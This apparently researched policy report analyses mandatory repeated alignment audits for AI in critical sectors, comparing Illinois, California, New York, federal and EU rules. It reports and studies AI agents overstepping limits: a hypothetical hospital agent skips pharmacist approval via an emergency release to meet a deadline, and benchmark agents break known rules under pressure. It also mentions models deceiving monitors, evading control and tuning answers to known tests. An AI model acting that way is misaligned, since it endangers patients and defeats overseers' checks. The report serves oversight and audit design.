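# Mandatory repeated alignment checks and audits for AI in critical sectors

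## What alignment checks and audits are, and why they would be repeated

An alignment check is a test or review of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system stays within the aims and limits that its developers and operators have set. An audit is a larger, systematic examination of evidence, in which a qualified party establishes whether claims are true or whether an organisation meets a standard. Governments, including that of Illinois, have begun to require outside audits of the companies that develop AI. Regulators of hospitals, banks, power grids and transport already require repeated checks of the systems used in those sectors. A mandate for repeated alignment checks would combine these two kinds of requirement. The law would oblige someone to establish, at each check, that the AI used in those sectors does what its operators intend and nothing they have forbidden.

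### The terms, with one invented example

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent that reads patients' charts and drafts medication orders. A pharmacist must approve each order before it reaches the ward. The ordering software has an emergency release that skips this approval. Hospital rules reserve it for doctors whose patient is in immediate danger, but the agent's account happens to have permission to use it.

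In this report, "alignment" means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend, within the limits they set. Researchers mostly use the word for an activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, defines it in its glossary as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, also defines it as an effort. This report treats alignment as a property of the system because a measure of effort is of little use to an auditor.

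An alignment check probes that property at one point. In the invented hospital, it might be a single staged case in which an order is ready, the pharmacist is out, the emergency release is available, and a tester watches what the agent does. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a behavioural check as a finite procedure that interacts with an agent by a fixed protocol and produces its outcome from observable behaviour alone. Because the procedure is finite, it can leave situations untested. The staged case, for example, gives no information about what the agent does when the pharmacist is present and refuses.

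Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. Suppose the tester repeats the staged case with 500 fictitious patients and the agent uses the emergency release 4 times. This evaluation measures how often the agent uses the release, but does not determine whether that rate is acceptable. Verification establishes whether a claim is true. If the agent's developer has told the hospital that the agent never releases an order without a pharmacist, those 4 releases show that the claim is false. Systems engineers use "verification" in a related sense, to mean showing that a system meets its specification. They pair it with validation, which means checking whether the specification was the right one. If the hospital forgot to include the rule about the emergency release in the specification, an agent could meet the specification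 and still be unsuitable for the hospital.

An audit draws on all of these. The auditor would read the 500 results, ask who chose the patients, inspect the account's permissions, go through the ward's records and interview the pharmacists, and would then state a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The phrase "alignment audit" can also refer more narrowly to an investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits this usage to Marks and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025. A hospital regulator would want to know about hidden objectives, and also about more ordinary failures, such as an agent that has no hidden objective but uses the emergency release because the orders were due at noon.

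### Accurate and still misaligned

The noon deadline shows why measuring accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose the ward has asked for all of the day's orders by noon, and the pharmacist leaves for an urgent case with two still unapproved. The agent sends both through the emergency release, and both have the correct drug and dose. It would get full marks on an accuracy test, which compares its orders with what an expert would have prescribed. But it has bypassed the one person whose job is to catch wrong orders, and it will presumably do so again when an order is wrong. An agent that stopped and reported the two orders as outstanding would have finished less of its task but stayed within its limits.

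In experiments, AI agents have broken rules that had appeared in their own sessions in order to finish a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 openly available models through 97 office dilemmas in seven simulated organisations, one of them a regional health system. An agent could complete each task in full only by breaking a rule; the best outcome within the rule fell slightly short of the goal. When the rule was in an internal document and the software pressed the agent to finish, the agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs on average. In 98.3% of those violations, the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's session before it first used a work tool, and in a sample of transcripts the agent had usually written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests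 for the same behaviour, using a performance target as the pressure.

In these simulations, every approver was away and the agent could not ask a colleague, so stopping was the only permitted course. Real workplaces offer more options, so the rate should not be generalized to real hospitals. The distinction between the two properties still applies, because a score for completed tasks would have counted these violations as successes.

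### Critical sectors and the two kinds of AI in them

Critical sectors, such as health, energy, water, transport and finance, are those whose failure endangers life, safety or essential services. These sectors use two kinds of AI, which need rather different checks.

One kind is a fixed component with a single function, such as software that marks possible fractures on an X-ray or forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity. Its inputs and outputs have known types, and a tester can compare its answers with correct ones. It has few opportunities to do anything forbidden, so for most purposes checking its alignment means checking its accuracy and reliability.

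The other kind is the agent built on a general model. An agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Casper and Mindermann distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. The hospital agent is of this kind. It is also a system in the engineer's sense, made up of a model and everything around it, which here means the instructions it receives, the ordering software, and the account with its permissions. The account determines whether the agent can use the emergency release, and the model and instructions together determine whether it does.

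General-purpose models are also difficult for regulators who are used to supervising one industry each. Brundage and colleagues point out that earlier technologies entered specific, well-defined domains, while the most capable AI is entering many critical sectors at once. The same model may draft medication orders and answer a bank's customers, so a single change to it would affect both.

### Why one check is not enough

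The simplest reason to repeat audits is that developers update their models. If the developer of the hospital's agent replaces the underlying model, the hospital's last audit describes a system it no longer uses, even though the hospital itself has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes.

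A model's behavior can also change greatly when its setting changes, even if the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested each of their rules in two versions of an otherwise identical environment. In one, the user stated the rule in the instruction. In the other, the rule was in an internal document, and the work tools showed which items it covered. With no added pressure to finish, one model, Gemma 4 31B, broke the rule in 1.5% of tasks when the user stated it and in 66.0% when it was in the document. All 12 models broke the document rules more often, though for some the difference was very small. Telling the models to keep going until the task was done raised the average violation rate for document rules from 32.2% to 43.6%.

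In the invented hospital, this could happen through a routine edit, when someone in the IT department shortens the agent's instructions and moves the rule about the emergency release into the pharmacy handbook with the other rules. Nobody would think of that as a change to the AI, but it could make a check from the week before worthless. It might also do no harm, since *GLM 5.3*, another model in the experiment, broke document rules in only 1.0% of tasks even under pressure. The hospital would have to test again to find out. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) states the general point in its title.

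Some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed failures that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that something had gone wrong. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro that would delete certain data. The assistant wrote code that removed entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. Its mistaken assumption came to light only when the user ran the code and reported losing everything.

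These reasons call for different kinds of repetition. After an update or a change of setting, an auditor can learn a good deal by running the old tests again. But rerunning them won't reveal faults they never covered, so someone also has to collect what went wrong in use and turn it into new tests. A mandate that only required the same examination every year would therefore lose much of the benefit of repeating audits.

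### Who passes evidence to whom

Evidence about the hospital's agent comes first from the developer, the organisation that trained the model or built the system. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, and it passes some of this to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own operations. Here the deployer is the hospital, which adds its rules, the permissions it granted the agent, and the records of what the agent did on the wards, none of which the developer has. The auditor collects evidence from both and sends a conclusion to the regulator, which decides whether the agent may go on working.

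Information can be lost at each step. A hospital may never learn what the developer's tests left out, so it cannot tell its auditor. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal covers only developers, argue that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. They also hold that audits of developers need sector-specific checks alongside them. Casper and Mindermann extend responsibility for agents further, to cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that no single party can ensure an agent's reliability. This complicates a mandate, because a legal duty has to fall on a specific party.

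### What an auditor may see

How much an audit can establish depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the most commonly used levels of access. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the values it computes while working on an input.

| Access | What the auditor may do | In the invented hospital |
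|---|---|---|
| Behavioural ("black-box") | Give the system inputs and observe its outputs | Stage cases with fictitious patients and see which orders the agent sends |
| Grey-box | See part of the internal information, such as the model's written reasoning | Look for the emergency-release rule in the agent's reasoning before it acts |
| White-box | Examine weights and activations, and train the model further | Search the model itself for behaviour that no staged case has triggered |
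| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, code, training data and internal test results | Compare the developer's own findings with what it told the hospital |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats behavioural access as the minimum an audit needs. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about that system, and queries are easy to repeat, which is useful when the law requires repeated checks. Casper and colleagues accept that such queries are useful but think they are far too weak on their own. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

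Developers reasonably worry that anyone who can copy a model's weights can take the product. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy it.

*Position* (2026) ranks the levels on a single scale, with outside-the-box access just above behavioural access and a further "state-embedded" level at the top. The scale makes laws easier to compare, but it obscures the different uses of each kind of access. An auditor needs the weights to examine the model's internals and the documents to review how the developer tested it. For the hospital agent, documents and records may well be more useful than the weights, because so much depends on permissions and on where someone wrote down a rule.

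### The question for a mandate

An auditor can already stage the case of the absent pharmacist, read the ward's records and find out whether the agent's account has a permission it should not have. Other parts of the work are much harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Laws may also assume more access than independent verifiers can obtain, a shortfall known as the audit gap. Audits also differ in how much confidence they can support, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A legislator who wants to require repeated alignment checks in critical sectors therefore needs to know which parts of the duty can be carried out today, and which would require hospitals and developers to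 prove things that nobody yet knows how to prove.

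## What existing laws already require

Two kinds of law might already require repeated alignment checks. Laws on frontier developers regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, however customers use those models, while laws on uses apply to any AI system working in a setting such as a hospital, bank or power grid. Checking the hypothetical hospital agent would need provisions from both, because the developer trained the model and the hospital gave the agent its permissions.

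In the United States, states have led in regulating frontier AI developers. Illinois has gone furthest, with the first US law requiring them to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", the companies in this group whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

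These thresholds depend on the size of the training run and of the company, not on where the model is used. Suppose the hospital bought its agent from a start-up with revenue of $20 million, which had built it on a large company's model. The large company would have to undergo an audit, but the start-up and the hospital would not, even though the start-up wrote the agent's instructions and the hospital gave the agent's account the emergency release. "Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party, so a hospital that runs an agent only on its own wards is not deploying a model.

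### What the annual audit examines

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten matters, but the company decides what to promise on each. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses third parties to assess the risks, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

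The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the company must retain a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework and the related publication duties. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend how to improve compliance. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The section does not require the auditor to test the model itself.

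Suppose the company that makes the hospital agent's model has promised in its framework to run 200 tests before each release for attempts to bypass human approval, and to hold back any model that fails more than two. The auditor would ask for the 200 results, count the failures and find out who approved the release. If the model failed once, the company has kept its promise. The auditor would not have to ask whether the tests resembled real work on a ward, or whether two failures was a sensible limit. A competitor with a vaguer framework might pass its audit with much less testing.

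The Illinois statute requires an audit of the developer's conduct. The audit involves the model only through what the developer promised to do with it. Lawyers' summaries can suggest that the model itself is audited. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also presents the law as requiring audits of models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to the text in calling it a "compliance audit".

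The Illinois statute could still come to require testing indirectly. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the company's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If the auditing profession came to regard fresh tests of the model as part of a competent audit, auditors in Illinois would presumably have to run them. That would depend on standards that the statute doesn't contain or direct anyone to write.

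### How much of alignment falls within the law

The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term decides which alignment failures an auditor will ever read about. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

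- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Weapons help is mainly a problem of malicious users. The other two items can cover a model that does something nobody asked for, and the last, evading a user's control, is close to misalignment. An agent that sends orders through the emergency release because the pharmacist is out is arguably doing this. But the threshold of 50 people excludes most such cases. A hospital agent that skips approval for two patients poses a catastrophic risk only if the same fault could injure dozens at once. The statute also doesn't specify whether 50 separate errors in 50 hospitals, all with the same cause, count as one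 incident. A developer could therefore write a compliant framework that never mentions this kind of rule-breaking.

The rules on incidents address misalignment more directly. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such behaviour is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The definition would not cover the hospital's agent concealing its use of the emergency release from the hospital's own monitoring, because the deception must be aimed at the developer.

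### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This is mostly what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The statute doesn't mention examining a model's weights or querying the model. An auditor could argue that the model itself is a necessary material. But the auditor's task is to judge compliance, so the company could reply that its test records are enough.

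Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

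DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public-records requests, so it apparently expected them to obtain one sometimes. The company has to keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward. The hospital has no special access beyond the public copy, and the redactions may cover the test results it would most want to see.

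Between audits, the state relies on what companies report about themselves. A large developer must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No outsider has to confirm any of this before a release. An annual audit could be out of date for most of the year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of how fast audit conclusions become outdated.

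Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, with annual revenue just above $500 million, that is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. A company violates the Act if it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework, so a deviation described by the auditor could become evidence in a lawsuit. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. An injured patient cannot, although the Act leaves duties under other laws in place.

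The first of these audits is more than a year away, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver a report. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to have it audited, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have little Illinois compliance to examine. By then, though, most covered companies will have followed a similar framework in California for two years.

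### California and New York: the same template without an audit

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on January 1, 2027. According to Latham & Watkins, both use the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois and require large developers to publish a framework. Neither requires an independent audit. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins call a "self-described policy commitment". A company that makes little use of outside assessors could comply by saying so.

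The two laws differ mainly in how they treat incidents and repeat offenders. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California caps penalties at $1 million, while New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to DLA Piper, California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act does not. This protection matters when a law requires no audit, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a published account is wrong.

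While SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would have required third parties to check every year whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, which is also the standard Illinois now uses. The checks would have begun only in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature enacted SB 53 without this requirement.

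Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a common regulatory model. Other states could easily copy the Illinois audit requirement, since it is one subsection added to a familiar text, but they would also copy its limits. To have auditors examine ordinary failures in hospitals, a legislature would have to change the definition of risk on which the whole model is based.

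Evidence gathered under one of these laws may still reach officials elsewhere. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) summarises a directive on AI-related cyber threats from Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger. The state's AI Task Force will ask companies for the confidential reports and briefings they have already given to other regulators, including New York's Department of Financial Services and the European AI Office. A hospital regulator could make the same request, but it would depend on the companies' cooperation unless the law gave it a right to the documents.

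### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, comes closer to addressing alignment than any of the state laws. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, and to have controls that stop the models from hacking or gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways.

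These controls are subject to three further layers of oversight. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of the company's board receives both reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. In the Illinois audit, a company with a weak framework can comply by following that framework. An auditor under the accord would check whether the company's monitoring works as intended, and could hardly do so without some evidence of what the models do.

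The accord is one page long, however, and leaves the difficult choices to its signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Companies are to develop standards in regular meetings. The published accounts mention no audit schedule and no duty to publish the results. They also mention no definition of alignment, so each company could measure something different.

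The accord also has no legal force, though its text allows that its steps might one day become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

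The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but that document must require independent third-party audits. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois differs from California and New York in accepting only a federal regime that includes such audits.

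### Laws on uses

A law that regulates AI by use, such as the European Union's AI Act, can cover the hospital and the start-up that the Illinois thresholds leave out. The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems in listed sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and systems in regulated products, regardless of the size of the company that trained the underlying model.

Some sectors also have their own recurring checks. Financial firms in the EU are subject to threat-led penetration testing under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) audits US grid operators, and US banks have supervisory guidance on the risks of the models they use. A sector's existing check may be a convenient place to add an alignment check, but the two can test for different things. Penetration testers act as attackers and look for a way into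 a firm's systems. They could find a hospital very hard to break into and still miss an agent that skips the pharmacist, because the agent misuses a permission it already has.

US states have also begun to regulate some uses of AI, though usually one named harm at a time. A California law enacted in 2026 requires developers of clinical decision tools to reduce known or predictable bias, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). This duty addresses bias in medical AI, but an agent could treat every group of patients equally and still send all their orders through the emergency release.

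Another of these laws, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people use for company and conversation. It requires independent child safety audits, and the Attorney General receives summaries. Penalties for intentional violations reach $15,000 per affected child, so they grow with the number of people harmed, which the Illinois penalties are not bound to do. Companion chatbots are not a critical sector. The law does show that a state can require outside audits because of what an AI product does to its users, without asking how much computing power went into it. (SB 813 and AB 1405, also from 2026, bear on who may carry out AI audits.)

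Colorado moved in the other direction in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the earlier law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

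### What Congress may leave to the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute settles how far states may go in regulating AI. The Trump administration has tried to restrain them without one. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

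The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. Its drafters worked from the same template as the states, and *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) describes a model that subverts its developer's controls in almost the same words SB 315 uses.

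The bill's clause on state law may matter more for a mandate in critical sectors. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bill would preserve state rules for deployers, users and state purchasing. Under that version, a state could probably not add an alignment test to a developer's audit. It could still refuse to buy untested agents for public hospitals, or require a hospital to test its agent, but the burden of proof would then fall on the hospital, which knows less about the model than the developer does.

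That version of the bill may be replaced. On November 19 Trahan proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she is rewriting the bill to reflect this proposal and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These audits would cover more of the work inside developers' laboratories, but not the hospital's use of AI.

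CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* reports that Pritzker's proposals for the new Congress include federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring. The proposals are broader than the law he signed in July, which lets developers choose their own tests.

In December 2026, the state laws and the accord provide for these checks on frontier developers:

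| Instrument | Who is checked | For what | How often | By whom | Is alignment examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Every year from January 1, 2028 | An independent third party that the developer hires | Only as far as the framework covers it; no test of the model required |
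| Illinois SB 315, internal-use summaries | The same developers | Catastrophic risk from their own use of their models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The developer | In part, because the framework must cover models that circumvent oversight |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents | No audit; reports on models and incidents | The developer | Only as far as it bears on catastrophic risk |
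| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents | No audit; reports on models and incidents | The developer | Only as far as it bears on catastrophic risk |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | No reported interval | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator | Yes, but with no common test or reported definition |

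## Defining the audited system and the claims it must meet

The White House accord calls for six companies to monitor the alignment of their models, but each company may decide what that means. A mandate for critical sectors has to be more specific. Before testing begins, the drafters of the law or the auditor must decide what the auditor will examine and which results would count as failure.

Suppose the invented hospital agent drafts 2 million medication orders a year for a large hospital, or about 5,500 a day. As before, the hospital bought the agent from a start-up that built it on a large company's model.

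### Model, deployed system or organisation

An auditor could examine the large company's model, the agent as it works on the wards, or the organisations that run and supply it.

Auditing the model is the cheapest choice, because one audit would serve every hospital and bank that uses it. The auditor could test whether the model correctly states the maximum dose of a drug, or how often it deceives users. But the model has no connection to the hospital's ordering software until someone builds one, so the auditor would learn nothing about the emergency release or the account that can use it. Brundage and colleagues list other settings that can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, including filters, memory and the rules that route a request to one model or another. They also warn that a system made of safe parts is not always safe. A model that refuses harmful requests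 in an ordinary chat may still cause harm inside an agent that makes many tool calls in a row. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying tendencies, so a model audit can overstate the system's risk as well as understate it.

An audit of the deployed system covers these settings. The European Commission takes a similar view in its draft guidelines of May 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft, the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It would treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose the same way, so that companies can't escape the law by dividing a system up. If the start-up used one component to read the chart, another to calculate the dose and another to write the order, an auditor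 following this principle would examine them together. Human involvement doesn't change the classification, so a high-risk agent would stay high-risk even though a pharmacist approves its drafts.

However, an audit of one system can miss a riskier one in the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The hospital might have its agent audited on the general wards while a trial version with wider permissions runs in intensive care. The auditor's favourable finding would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a judgement on the hospital's use of AI as a whole. The auditor also might not learn who is allowed to edit the agent's instructions, or whether anyone tests the edits.

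For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company the most important unit to audit, and they want auditors to combine evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. A company can protect its public product well, for instance, and still store the model's weights where a thief could copy them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the requirement in the EU's code for general-purpose models that developers allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An auditor could similarly ask a hospital who owns the risk that the agent skips the pharmacist, and who checks that person's work.

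A hospital could have good answers to all of this and still run an agent that skips the pharmacist. For a mandate in critical sectors, the deployed system therefore seems the best main unit to audit, because it is the smallest one that includes both the agent's behaviour and its permissions. The auditor would add evidence from the hospital about how it controls changes and from the developer about the model. Brundage and colleagues have good reasons to start from the company instead, but they are concerned with developers, which may have dangerous models that no customer has used.

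The audit report also has to identify the system precisely. For the hypothetical agent, it would record the model version, the text of the instructions, the table of dose limits, the tools, the account's permissions, the wards where the agent works and the procedure for approving its drafts. A reader could then tell whether the hospital still runs the system that the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and want the findings to lapse when a condition no longer holds.

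### Answering for a model the hospital cannot inspect

The hospital is answerable to its patients for that whole system, but the large company controls the model. Aviation and nuclear engineers can usually freeze a design once they have certified it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the user of a proprietary language model may be unable to do this, because its maintainer can update the model without notice.

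Suppose the large company releases an update that makes the model slightly worse at arithmetic, and the share of the agent's drafts that exceed a dose limit rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. The hospital would go from about two such drafts a week to about eight. The pharmacists would probably catch most of them, but they work on different wards and shifts, so it might take weeks for anyone to notice the increase. Even then, the hospital would not know whether to blame the model, the start-up's software or its own records.

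Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, if it substantially modifies someone else's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A hospital that used a general office assistant for a high-risk medical task could therefore take on a provider's duties without any of the original provider's knowledge of the system.

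What the hospital lacks is mostly information about changes to the model, about the developer's own tests and about faults at other hospitals. A purchase contract could supply much of this. It might contain terms such as these:

- The start-up names the exact version of the model and gives 30 days' notice before changing it. During those 30 days the hospital can run both versions on its own cases.
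- The start-up hands over its test results for similar uses, including the failures, and not just an overall score.
- If another customer finds a fault that could affect the hospital, the start-up reports it within three days.
- The hospital keeps a complete log of the agent's actions, in a form that an auditor can read without the start-up's help.
- The hospital's auditor may examine the start-up's documents and test environment under a duty of confidentiality.
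- The start-up obtains matching promises from the large company.

Without that last term, most of the others achieve little, because the start-up can't pass on information it never receives. The notice period also needs an exception. If the large company discovers a security hole, waiting a month to fix it would leave every hospital exposed, so the contract should allow an urgent repair with same-day notice and a test soon afterwards.

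A small start-up has little power to demand any of this from one of the world's largest companies, and a single hospital has less. Legislators could make such terms a condition of selling AI to the sector. Public hospitals could also demand them collectively when buying AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in government purchasing, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave US states free to set such purchasing rules.

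### Turning "aligned" into testable claims

The claim "the agent is aligned" is too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. The drafters have to replace it with statements that a test or record could disprove.

They can start from the intended use, which companies may already have to write down. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* explains that providers must describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, including how they expect people to use the system and what it can do. For the invented agent, this might be "drafting medication orders for adult inpatients, for a pharmacist to approve". Children and outpatients fall outside it. Within that boundary, the hospital makes four claims:

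1. Fewer than 1 draft in 10,000 exceeds the hospital's dose limit for that drug and patient.
2. No order that the agent drafts reaches a ward before a pharmacist has approved it.
3. The agent's reports of its own actions match the ordering software's log.
4. After an authorised person orders it to stop, the agent starts no further action.

Each claim needs a measure, a threshold, and a severity class. Severity matters because a failure such as an unapproved dose of morphine calls for a stronger response than a wrong time in a report. In this invented scheme, a failure is critical if it could seriously harm a patient and no other safeguard would prevent that harm, or if it disables a safeguard. It is major if it could cause harm once another safeguard fails, and minor if it is unlikely to harm anyone.

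| What the hospital requires | Measure | Threshold | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafts for anyone who is not an adult inpatient | None | Major |
| Forbidden action: exceeding a dose limit | Share of drafts above the limit | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 (so fewer than 200 a year) | Major; critical at ten times the limit or more |
| Human approval | Orders on a ward with no earlier approval in the log | None | Critical |
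| Truthful reporting | Shift reports that omit or misstate an action | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, and none that hides a missing approval | Minor for a wrong time; critical for a hidden missing approval |
| Response to a stop order | Actions started more than five seconds after the order | None, in drills or in real use | Critical |

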